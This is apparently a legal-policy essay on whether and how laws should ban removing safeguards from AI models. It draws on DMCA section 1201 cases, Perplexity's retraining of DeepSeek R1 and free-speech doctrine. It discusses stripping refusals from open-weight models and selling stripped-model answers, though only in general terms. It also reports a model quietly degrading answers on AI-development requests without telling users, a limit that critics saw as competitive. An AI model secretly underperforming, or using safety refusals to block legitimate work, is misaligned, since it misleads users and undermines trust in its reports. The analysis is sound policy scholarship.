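The *Chamberlain* court required a link to copyright infringement, while the *Lexmark* court required the lock to actually guard the copyrighted program. Judge Gilbert Merritt agreed with the result in *Lexmark* but warned that a manufacturer could get around that court's requirement by writing a more creative program and closing off other ways to read it. In his view, carmakers could then control the market for spare parts. He would have required companies to prove that the defendant's purpose was piracy.

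Not all courts have accepted the first limit either. In a 2010 case about software that played the online game *World of Warcraft* automatically, the Ninth Circuit refused to require a link to infringement because it found no such requirement in the statute.

### Tractor repair

Computers control much of a modern tractor, and a mechanic may need the manufacturer's software to diagnose a fault or make a new part work. A mechanic who breaks a digital lock on the tractor's programs risks violating section 1201, even though the farmer owns the tractor and nobody wants to copy anything.

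Farmers and repair groups therefore asked for an exemption in the copyright rulemaking that ended in October 2015. Deere & Company, the maker of John Deere tractors, opposed the exemption, arguing that owners had only an implied licence to use the software and that changing it could be dangerous. The EPA also objected, because access to a vehicle's software lets people disable its emissions controls. The agency's experience with diesel pickups suggests the concern was reasonable.

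The Librarian of Congress granted the exemption for diagnosis, repair and lawful modification but delayed it for a year so that other agencies could prepare. At first it covered only owners who did the work themselves, so it did little for farmers who relied on mechanics. The Librarian removed that restriction in 2018. Selling tools for breaking the locks remained illegal.

The exemption also did not require Deere to give anyone its repair software. Deere promised farmers better access in 2023, and Colorado passed a law that year requiring farm equipment manufacturers to provide it. In January 2025 the Federal Trade Commission and two states sued Deere, accusing it of illegally controlling the repair market, which Deere denied. Even without Section 1201, Deere could have withheld its software, but the section made it legally risky for others to develop a substitute.

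### Code that let patients read a glucose sensor

Abbott's FreeStyle Libre is a sensor worn on the skin that sends blood-sugar readings to a phone app called LibreLink. In 2019 someone published a patch for the app on GitHub. According to Techdirt's *Abbott Laboratories Sends Heavy-Handed Copyright Threat To Shut Down Diabetes Community Tool* (2019), the patch let people use the readings in other apps, including xDrip, which offered more detailed charts and predictions.

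In a notice to GitHub that November, Abbott (2019) complained that the project created "unauthorized derivative works" of LibreLink. This is an ordinary infringement claim, which does not depend on section 1201. Within days, Abbott sent a second notice accusing another project of providing unauthorised copies of its software. When Abbott (2023) complained again, GitHub gave at least some of the affected developers a chance to change their code before disabling anything, and told them how to contest the notice.

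The notice concerned Abbott's software. Flameeyes, a blogger who used the sensor daily, therefore called "silly and untrue" the claim by some people online that Abbott was asserting copyright in patients' own data. Abbott had an understandable interest in stopping people from distributing altered versions of a medical app. But the patients wanted their readings rather than the app, and Abbott's control of the software let it influence which other programs could use those readings, without a court having to decide whether this was a proper use of copyright.

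### Who chooses what the lock guards?

In each of these disputes, a company wanted to control something that copyright doesn't cover, such as spare remotes, refilled cartridges, repairs or sensor readings. Each product contained copyrighted software, so the company could argue that anyone who got round its restriction was breaking the protection on that software. Section 1201 makes this easier because it protects a lock regardless of why the manufacturer installed it. The *Chamberlain* court described how any manufacturer could add "a single copyrighted sentence" to a product, wrap it in trivial encryption and restrict the use of competing products.

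Courts rejected the worst claims under section 1201, including those brought by Chamberlain and Lexmark, and the Librarian of Congress eventually exempted tractor repair. Defenders of the law can fairly say that the courts and the exemption process corrected its overreach.

The corrections were slow and expensive, though. The order against Static Control kept its chip off the market for about 20 months. Other claims in the lawsuit lasted much longer, and part of the case reached the Supreme Court in 2014. Farmers waited until 2016, 18 years after Congress passed the law, for an exemption they could use. Static Control had about 1,000 employees and could pay for an appeal, but most small firms could not. Merritt pointed out that the cost of a long lawsuit can itself deter a smaller rival, especially if the rival has to prove that an exception applies.

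AI developers could use a badly drafted ban in much the same way. Suppose a company publishes an open-weight model that refuses to write code for a competitor's cloud service, and lists this refusal among its safeguards. A small firm then fine-tunes the model to remove the refusal. A law that protected whatever the developer called a safeguard would make this illegal. Adding such a refusal would also be easier than designing a lock for a printer, because it takes only some more training examples.

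### The altered DeepSeek model

DeepSeek, a Chinese company, released its open-weight model R1 in January 2025 under a licence that let anyone modify it. When asked about subjects that the Chinese government censors, such as the 1989 Tiananmen Square massacre, R1 often avoided the question or gave the government's position. In February 2025 Perplexity, an American AI search company, published a version it had retrained to answer such questions.

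Perplexity identified about 300 censored topics, collected about 40,000 training prompts in several languages, and fine-tuned R1 to give factual answers. It tested the new model on more than 1,000 questions and reported that the model answered the sensitive ones and reasoned about as well as the original.

An American would probably call the original behaviour censorship, but Chinese regulators treat it as part of AI safety. China's 2023 rules require generative AI services offered to the public to uphold "core socialist values". Under a technical standard issued the next year, companies should check that their models refuse at least 95% of a set of forbidden questions. This is almost the same kind of measurement as the refusal rate in the sample clause. A law that protected every refusal a developer had installed would have made Perplexity's work illegal, even in a country where China's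 censorship rules did not apply.

Perplexity was not neutral when it modified R1. It chose which topics counted as censored and what a good answer looked like, and it named the new model R1 1776, after the year of American independence. A Chinese user might reasonably suspect that American politics had replaced Chinese politics in the model. But the original R1 remained available, so people could compare the two, and users who wanted to discuss Tiananmen Square now had a capable model that would do so.

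People who strip models of all their refusals also say that they are removing censorship, so that description alone cannot justify an exemption. Perplexity's fine-tuning targeted particular political topics, but a program that removes refusals in general may make a model willing to discuss both Tiananmen Square and nerve agents. A ban should treat these cases differently, and it can if the legal test is only whether the model still refuses specified dangerous requests.

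### Claude Fable 5 and requests about AI development

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 with several new safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the safety document published with the model, says the safeguards respond to requests about four subjects: cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, attempts to train another model on Claude's answers, and work that would speed up the development of the most advanced AI. The safeguards for the first two subjects protect people from attacks and weapons, while those for the other two mostly affect companies that might compete with Anthropic.

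The AI-development limit caused the row because it was secret at first. When a user asked for help with, for example, systems for training very large models, Fable would still answer, but Anthropic would make the answer less useful without telling the user. Sharon Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reports that Anthropic expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic.

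Researchers objected within hours. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called the policy "anti-science". Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, wrote that it strengthened the argument that "AI safety has been hype to justify monopolistic behavior by labs". Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast AI, complained that Anthropic would use its best model for advanced AI research while sabotaging anyone else who tried. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* inferred that the company was worried about rivals, especially in China, building competing models. But *Claude Fable 5 curbs* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the fiercest reaction came from researchers in the West.

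Anthropic apologised the day after the release and made the limit visible. Its apps now send flagged requests to a less capable model and tell the user. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, quotes Anthropic's explanation that a visible safeguard has to be more robust because users can probe it for weaknesses, while an invisible one can be narrower and ready sooner. Willison welcomed the change but wanted Anthropic to drop this category of refusals.

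Anthropic defends the limit itself by saying that its model could help other developers build powerful AI without comparable safeguards. It says the limit is narrow and should not affect most AI research. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz thought Anthropic had legitimate reasons to keep others from using Fable to build frontier models, even if some of those reasons were competitive. He thought its mistake was to hide the limit.

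The limit may have both a safety motive and a business motive. If faster AI development is dangerous, limiting help with it could reduce the danger. But the limit applies to outside developers however good their safeguards are, and Anthropic's terms of service already barred customers from using Claude to build competing models. A heading in the revised system card calls the original measures "competitive use safeguards". A court would struggle to decide how much of such a limit was for safety and how much was for business.

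Fable is a closed model, so its users cannot remove the limit from its weights. But if a developer put a similar limit in an open-weight model, a removal ban could expose a firm that removed it to build a rival product to a penalty meant for people who help terrorists. Anthropic may enforce its commercial terms as far as contract law allows, but the state should not add a criminal penalty for breaking them.

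### Competition and small developers

Small companies increasingly do work that only AI laboratories did a few years ago. Ready (2026), in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, describes training custom search and ranking models for a small travel app, and adapting a type of model that had been frontier research five years earlier. Ready worried that nobody could say where "frontier AI development" ended and ordinary product work began. Anthropic's examples of what it would limit, such as designing specialised chips for AI, are very different from building a travel app. But a vague boundary matters more when crossing it is a crime, and small developers are less able to pay for legal advice on where it lies.

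Such companies can also build on open-weight models. Masnick compares these models to Linux, which now runs much of the internet, and expects many future products to depend on them. If a developer could decide which changes to its model were legal, it could allow those that brought in business and forbid those that produced competitors.

Even a narrow ban would have some effect on competition, because the public test in the sample clause and checks on customers cost money. If they came to $20,000 a year, a company with $10 million in revenue would spend 0.2% of it on them, while a two-person firm earning $200,000 would spend a tenth. Model hosts might also remove lawful models to avoid trouble, which would hurt a small developer with no other way to reach users. The capability threshold in the sample clause would reduce these effects by exempting models that could do little harm, but it would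 not help a small firm that builds on one of the most capable models.

A ban on every stripped open-weight model could bring customers to developers of closed models. Anthropic, for example, offers Mythos 5, a version of Fable with some safeguards lifted, to a small number of vetted partners. Under such a ban, security testers who needed a stripped model would have to apply to companies like Anthropic and accept their terms. The sample clause avoids this by letting any supplier serve customers whose identity and purpose it has checked. An agency would have to publish clear rules for those checks, or only large suppliers would risk offering the service.

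A narrow ban could also help open-weight developers. If legislators can act against suppliers of dangerous models whose safeguards have been removed, they may be less inclined to restrict the original models. Clear instructions may also make hosts less likely to remove too much. These benefits are speculative, but small developers would lose more from a general restriction on open weights than from a ban on a few altered models.

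### Four ways to keep a ban narrow

A legislature could begin by limiting the ban to a closed list of harms, so that it protected refusals to help with mass killing, for example, but not refusals to discuss Tiananmen Square or write code for a competitor. The list has to be specific, because if it included "catastrophic risk" in general, a developer could argue that it covered limits on AI development. Anthropic defends its own limit as a way to reduce the dangers of powerful AI. Later legislatures could still add copyright infringement or election misinformation, but only by a public vote, whereas a developer can add a refusal whenever it trains a new model.

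The law could also require a link between removing the safeguard and serious harm, much as the *Chamberlain* court required a link to infringement. The sample clause does this by covering a model only if tests show that it could give substantial help towards serious harm. The government should have to prove this, so that a small developer does not have to prove that its model is harmless. Requiring proof that a particular stripped model had contributed to an attack would be too strict, because prosecutors would seldom know which model an attacker had used and could act only after people had been hurt. Merritt's test of purpose would not work either, because an uploader may dislike refusals without wishing to help criminals.

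A legislature needs both the closed list, which limits the refusals the law protects, and the link to harm, which limits the models it covers. Without the link, the ban would cover a weak model that refuses questions about nerve agents but couldn't answer them usefully anyway. The ban would protect political and commercial refusals in any model powerful enough to be dangerous if the law had no list.

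Denying companies a private right to sue would remove much of the temptation to misuse the law. Chamberlain and Lexmark could go to court because a companion provision lets anyone injured by a section 1201 violation sue. A public prosecutor would have had little interest in a case about garage remotes. Similarly, only the agency should be able to send notices requiring model hosts to act. If developers could demand removals under the ban, they might get what they wanted without suing, as companies often do with copyright notices.

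This would not keep companies out of enforcement entirely. They could still send complaints to the agency, and the FBI arrested Sklyarov after a complaint from Adobe. They could also bring any copyright or contract claims they had. Public enforcement may fail if a government loses interest, as it did in the criminal cases over truck defeat devices. Letting state attorneys general bring cases would guard against that, but it would give more officials a chance to use the law for political ends. Strict limits on what the law covers therefore matter more than who enforces it.

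If a ban on removing safeguards expired after, say, five years, legislators would have to look again at how people had used it, and its supporters would have to show that it was still worth having. Copyright law instead makes the ban on breaking digital locks permanent and lets the exemptions expire. In 2012 the Librarian of Congress declined to keep an exemption for customers who unlocked newly bought mobile phones to switch networks, and Congress had to pass a law in 2014 to restore it.

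Legislatures sometimes renew expiring laws with little scrutiny, or let useful ones lapse because they are busy. Five years is also a long time in AI, so a small company wrongly caught by the ban could go out of business before the review. The agency should be able to remove a model from its list at any time, and anyone affected should be able to request removal and get an answer within weeks. The agency should also publish every notice it sends to a host and every successful appeal. When the ban came up for renewal, legislators could see whether the agency had mostly acted against dangerous models or against some company's competitors.

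## Would a ban survive free-speech challenges?

Limiting a ban to a closed list of harms would keep it from spreading to political and commercial refusals, but could make it harder to defend under the First Amendment. American courts are most suspicious of laws that single out particular subjects, as a law protecting a model's refusals to explain nerve agents would. This objection matters only if the law restricts speech, which may depend on whether it punishes someone for editing weights at home, uploading them, explaining how to edit them, or selling answers from a model whose safeguards have been removed.

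### Strict and intermediate scrutiny

Judge Tatel (2022) explains in *Green v. United States Department of Justice* that a federal court takes three steps to decide whether a law violates free speech in a particular case. It first asks whether the activity is speech. If so, it then asks whether the law is "content based", meaning that it applies because of the topic discussed or the message expressed. Finally, it applies strict scrutiny to a content-based law or intermediate scrutiny to a content-neutral one.

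If a city bans loudspeakers in its parks after 10 p.m., intermediate scrutiny applies, because the ban affects speeches regardless of what anyone says. The city must show that the ban furthers a substantial interest unrelated to suppressing expression, and that it restricts speech no more than that interest requires. Letting the neighbours sleep would probably be enough. If the city banned only speeches about war, it would face strict scrutiny, which most laws fail, and would have to prove that it had a compelling interest and no less restrictive way to serve it.

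### When code counts as speech

In the 1990s the U.S. government required a licence to export strong encryption software, and counted posting the software online as an export. Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student in mathematics at Berkeley, wanted to share an encryption program called Snuffle. The State Department refused permission for both the code and his academic paper about it, according to *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights* (Rozenshtein, 2024).

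A Ninth Circuit panel ruled for Bernstein in 1999. It distinguished source code, which programmers write and read, from object code, which computers run. It held that cryptographers use source code to express ideas, much as mathematicians use equations. The court then withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, but the dispute ended before the rehearing.

In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a professor challenged export rules that restricted him from posting encryption source code online to show how computers work. The Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code, comparing it to a musical score, which most people cannot read but musicians use to communicate. The court sent the case back without deciding whether the export rules were valid. People often cite *Junger* and *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* for the slogan "code is speech", but neither case left a binding ruling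 that the government must let anyone publish a program.

The Third Circuit took a narrower view in February 2026. Defense Distributed, a Texas company, publishes files for making guns on 3D printers, including a single-shot plastic pistol called the Liberator. *Is Code Protected Speech?* (2026) recounts that the company kept publishing after settling with the federal government. In 2018 New Jersey made it a crime to give unlicensed people in the state any digital model that "may be used to program" a printer to make a gun or its parts, and the company sued.

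Judge Krause (2026), in *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey*, accepted that code can be speech but held that "purely functional code" is not. She rejected the comparison with musical scores because playing music is always expressive, whereas code can make a machine do something that expresses nothing. She also borrowed law professor Orin Kerr's objection that robbing a bank is an effective way to teach bank robbery, but the First Amendment doesn't protect it. Under her test, a court must consider the code's technical form, how people use it, who is communicating with whom, what the code is for, and what it communicates, if anything.

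The Third Circuit dismissed the case because the complaint failed to explain what the gun files were and how people used them, and the company had turned down a chance to add those details. The court did not decide whether the files were speech. A federal trial court in Florida adopted the same test two weeks later, according to Blackman and Flores (2026), in *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari*. Blackman and Flores, who represent the company, have asked the Supreme Court to follow *Junger* instead, so that a government would have to justify any restriction on code that communicates with people, even if the code also does something. New Jersey filed its opposition on 25 November, according to the U.S. Supreme Court's docket for *Defense Distributed v. Davenport* (2026). At the start of December the Court had not said whether it would take the case.

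### How section 1201 survived

The closest precedent for a ban on removing safeguards is the lawsuit that the cryptographer Matthew Green brought against section 1201. His co-plaintiff, the engineer Andrew Huang, wanted to sell NeTVCR, a device that would defeat the copy protection on high-definition video, and to publish its code. The federal appeals court for the District of Columbia ruled against them in 2022 and 2024.

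In the 2022 decision, the government conceded that code written for people to read is expressive, so Tatel moved straight to whether section 1201 is content based. He concluded that it is content neutral, relying on a recent Supreme Court case about a city that restricted signs advertising things sold elsewhere. An official had to read a sign to apply that rule, but only to find out where the business was. Similarly, a court has to read a program to learn whether it breaks a digital lock, but section 1201 does not depend on any idea the program expresses.

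The law then easily passed intermediate scrutiny. The government had a substantial interest in encouraging copyright owners to release their work online, and evidence that they would withhold it without protection. Huang's device would have let people record almost anything a television could show. He devoted most of his brief to strict scrutiny and offered no substantial rebuttal to the government's case under the intermediate standard.

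By 2024 the plaintiffs in *Green v. United States Department of Justice* had dropped their individual claims and argued that section 1201 restricted so much speech that it was invalid for everyone. A court accepts this argument only if a law's unconstitutional applications greatly outweigh its lawful ones. Judge Pillard (2024) found that section 1201 came nowhere near that standard. She reasoned that breaking a digital lock communicates nothing, and that selling the means to do it is no more expressive than selling lock picks to people who break into bookshops. Much of what section 1201 forbids has no connection with speech, such as breaking the lock on a smart alarm clock to repair it. A teacher who wanted to show a film clip in class could do so without breaking the disc's lock, by playing the disc and fast-forwarding to the clip.

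Pillard left open whether section 1201 could be unconstitutional when applied to a particular speaker. Her reasoning would also be harder to apply to a law about language models, because that law would cover only machines whose main product is text. Section 1201 covers tractors and alarm clocks as well as films, which helped to show that Congress was not targeting expression.

### Are a model's weights speech?

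No court appears to have decided this. Rozenshtein, who teaches law at the University of Minnesota, argues that weights are not speech because people do not use them to communicate with each other. A programmer can understand source code by reading it, but even an expert learns almost nothing from looking at a model's billions of weights without running the model or analysing it by computer. *Securing the Weights* (Trevino and Nikolich, 2026) similarly concludes that sharing weights is conduct because the weights are mainly functional.

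An opposing article in Lawfare argues that language models differ from models of protein folding or the game of Go because they model "pure speech". It concludes that language models have a clear claim to be a form of pure speech themselves, and that restrictions on them should face strict scrutiny.

Rozenshtein has the better argument about the file itself. Although a model learns from books, people can't read its weights as they would a book. How people use the file raises a harder question. Krause discusses an older case that treated aeronautical charts as tools, like a compass, and a book about mushrooms as expression. A model's weights resemble the charts, but people use them to generate answers, many of which are closer to the mushroom book. Rozenshtein accepts that a restriction on weights might violate users' rights if it stopped them from using a model, just as the government could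 not ban the sale of a video game by calling its object code functional.

### Applying the tests to four acts

Someone who edits a model's weights at home isn't communicating with anyone. A court that followed Judge Pillard's reasoning would treat this as conduct, like picking a lock, and would probably uphold a ban. The person's best reply is that they want to read what the altered model writes. They could cite *Stanley v. Georgia* (1969), in which the Supreme Court held that a state could not punish a man for keeping obscene films at home, even though it could punish people for selling them.

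Pillard answered a similar argument by saying that the right to read does not guarantee access to everything a reader might want, partly because authors may control their own work. That answer is weaker for an open-weight model because its developer has already released it to the public, often with permission to change it.

Publishing altered weights is a closer case. Under Krause's test, an uploader who posts a file for strangers to run is mostly supplying instructions to a machine. A researcher who sends the same file to a colleague studying how refusal works has a better claim to protection, since the file is part of their scientific discussion. Rozenshtein adds that someone might publish weights as a protest against AI regulation. The First Amendment would then apply, but he thinks the government would still win if the ban served an important interest unrelated to suppressing the protest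 and restricted no more speech than necessary.

Instructions for removing safeguards have the strongest protection. An article that explains the method in English is speech under any of these tests, and a law against it would restrict that speech because of its subject. Green planned to publish a textbook containing code that could defeat digital locks. The government's lawyer told the court that the book would be legal even if a reader could assemble a working tool from it.

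A publisher who means to help criminals may lose this protection. In 1997 a federal appeals court let the relatives of murder victims sue the publisher of a manual for contract killers. The publisher had conceded, for the purposes of the case, that it intended to assist murderers. Most papers and blog posts about refusals are not published with that intent.

A ready-made removal program is closer to Huang's device or the DVD program, and a legislature could justify a ban on supplying one by pointing to what the program does. Source code published with a research paper falls somewhere between a program and an article, so a ban on removal software should exempt publication for teaching and research.

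An inference provider such as Abliteration sells answers from a model stripped of its safeguards, and answers look much more like speech than weights do. *Why the First Amendment Protects AI* (2026), from the advocacy group TechFreedom, argues that AI outputs are expressive and have the same protection as other expression. *Should the First Amendment Protect Generative AI Outputs*, from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, points out that courts have protected recipes and instruction manuals. Charging for the answers makes no difference, because books are protected even though they are sold.

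Courts have not settled whether a chatbot's answers are speech. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida, hearing a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide, said she was not prepared at that stage to treat the output of Character.AI's chatbots as speech. But she let the company rely on its users' right to receive that output. An inference provider could make the same argument for its customers. Inference providers are the easiest suppliers to catch, but they may also have the strongest free-speech defence against a ban on supply.

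### Does the ban regulate function or content?

The government's best argument is that a ban like the one in the sample clause regulates what a product can do. The ban applies regardless of the supplier's views on AI or chemistry. The agency reads the model's answers only to measure whether a safety feature still works, just as the official read the signs only to locate a business. Anyone may still publish the same facts, and customers with a legitimate need can get the model from a supplier that checks who they are. Krause wrote that laws against distributing destructive viruses or ransomware do not automatically violate the First Amendment, and a model that can break into a company's network without help has a lot in common with malware.

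The challenger's best argument starts from the agency's test. Suppose two models have the same knowledge, but one refuses to explain how to make a nerve agent and the other explains it. The law allows a company to supply the model that refuses and may punish it for supplying the one that explains, so the difference lies in what the model will say. The harm also depends on a person reading the answer and acting on it, whereas a program that unlocks a DVD works even if nobody understands its code. On this view, the law is like one that allows shops to sell a chemistry encyclopedia only with certain pages removed.

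The government has a stronger argument for protecting safeguards against hacking, because a model can write and carry out an attack without anyone reading the code. A legislature should draft the part of the law on weapons recipes to survive strict scrutiny, because the challenger's argument is stronger there.

A legislature could try to avoid strict scrutiny by naming no subjects and protecting every refusal that a developer installs, much as section 1201 protects the lock on a film whatever the film contains. But the law would then also cover political and commercial refusals, so it would restrict far more speech with much less reason. A court might still find it content based, since it would give legal force to whatever topics developers had chosen. A closed list of subjects is the better choice, even if courts apply a stricter test to it.

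A law can survive strict scrutiny. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Supreme Court applied a more demanding test than intermediate scrutiny and still upheld a ban on giving training and expert advice to foreign terrorist groups, even for peaceful purposes. But that ban covered only help given in coordination with the groups or under their direction, and someone who uploads a model usually has no contact with the people who download it.

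Preventing mass killing is a compelling interest. The government would find it harder to show that the ban serves that interest, because people would still have many ways around it. Even under intermediate scrutiny, the government must show that the harm is real and that the law will reduce it. The capability tests in the sample clause would help show that the harm is real, despite the lack of well-documented attacks, but the government would still need evidence that restricting supply makes misuse harder.

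### Licences and compelled reports

A rule requiring people to get permission before publishing would face a separate objection. Courts call such a rule a prior restraint and presume it unconstitutional if it lets officials approve or reject speech by its content. Pillard held that the three-yearly exemptions from section 1201 are not a licensing system for speech, because people break digital locks for many reasons that have nothing to do with expression. She contrasted them with a city's permits for newspaper racks, since every rack distributes speech. A licence to publish research on stripped models would be uncomfortably close to those permits and to Bernstein's export licence. The law should therefore exempt research papers and let a host or uploader quickly challenge the agency's removal notices in court.

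Requiring developers to publish the results of attempts to strip safeguards from their models could also be challenged, because the state would be compelling speech. Elon Musk's company xAI has made this objection to AB 2013, a California law that requires developers to disclose information about their training data. According to the legal research group LawAI, Judge Bernal refused to block the law but reviewed it more closely than courts usually review disclosure rules. He also warned that xAI had "a distinct possibility" of eventually winning. xAI has appealed. A requirement to report plain test results to the agency would probably survive a challenge more easily than a requirement to publish the company's opinions about catastrophic risk.

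### Fair notice

A ban could also fail because it is too vague. A law violates the constitutional guarantee of due process if it does not give an ordinary person fair notice of what is illegal, or if it is so loose that officials can enforce it against whomever they like. This applies even to laws that have nothing to do with speech.

Defense Distributed argued that "may be used" was too vague, because a file that is useless to one programmer may be useful to another. Krause disagreed, because the New Jersey law covers only digital models that can program a printer to make a gun or its parts, and whether a file can do that is a question of fact. A law is vague if it is unclear which fact the prosecution must prove. That fact may sometimes be hard to prove, but this alone doesn't make the law vague, since the prosecution must prove it beyond reasonable doubt anyway.

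A ban on "unsafe" models, or on weakening "reasonable safeguards", could fail this test. A developer might consider a refusal to discuss drug doses essential while a hospital considers it a defect, and a judge could not tell from the statute who was right. The sample clause is much clearer because it depends on a list of models and a measured fall in refusals. Chance variation in the scores would make some cases hard to prove without making the rule vague.

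A secret test would be the weak point, because an uploader could fairly object to a conviction based on requests that nobody outside the agency had seen. The clause partly addresses this by protecting suppliers who honestly run the public test and pass. It should also provide that a low score on the secret requests can lead only to a notice to stop supplying the model, and that only suppliers who ignore the notice can be punished.

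### The question in European human-rights law

Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights protects the freedom to receive and impart information. The European Court of Human Rights has long applied it to the means of transmitting information as well as the content. The court might therefore spend less time than an American court deciding whether weights are speech, and it would not have to choose between strict and intermediate scrutiny.

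A government would have to show that the ban was "prescribed by law", which includes being clear enough for people to foresee its effects, and that it pursued a legitimate aim such as public safety or preventing crime. It would also have to show that the ban was "necessary in a democratic society", which mainly means proportionate. The Court usually leaves national authorities some room to judge whether a measure is necessary.

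A ban on supplying a few dangerous models would have a good chance of surviving if it included access for vetted users and a right of appeal, but a ban on papers about model refusals would probably fail. The European Court of Human Rights would also consider whether a measure blocked lawful material by accident. In *Ahmet Yıldırım v. Turkey* (2012), it found a violation of freedom of expression after Turkey blocked all of Google Sites to suppress one website, which cut off a student's unrelated academic pages. An order that shut down an entire model host because of a few models with their safeguards removed would invite the same objection.
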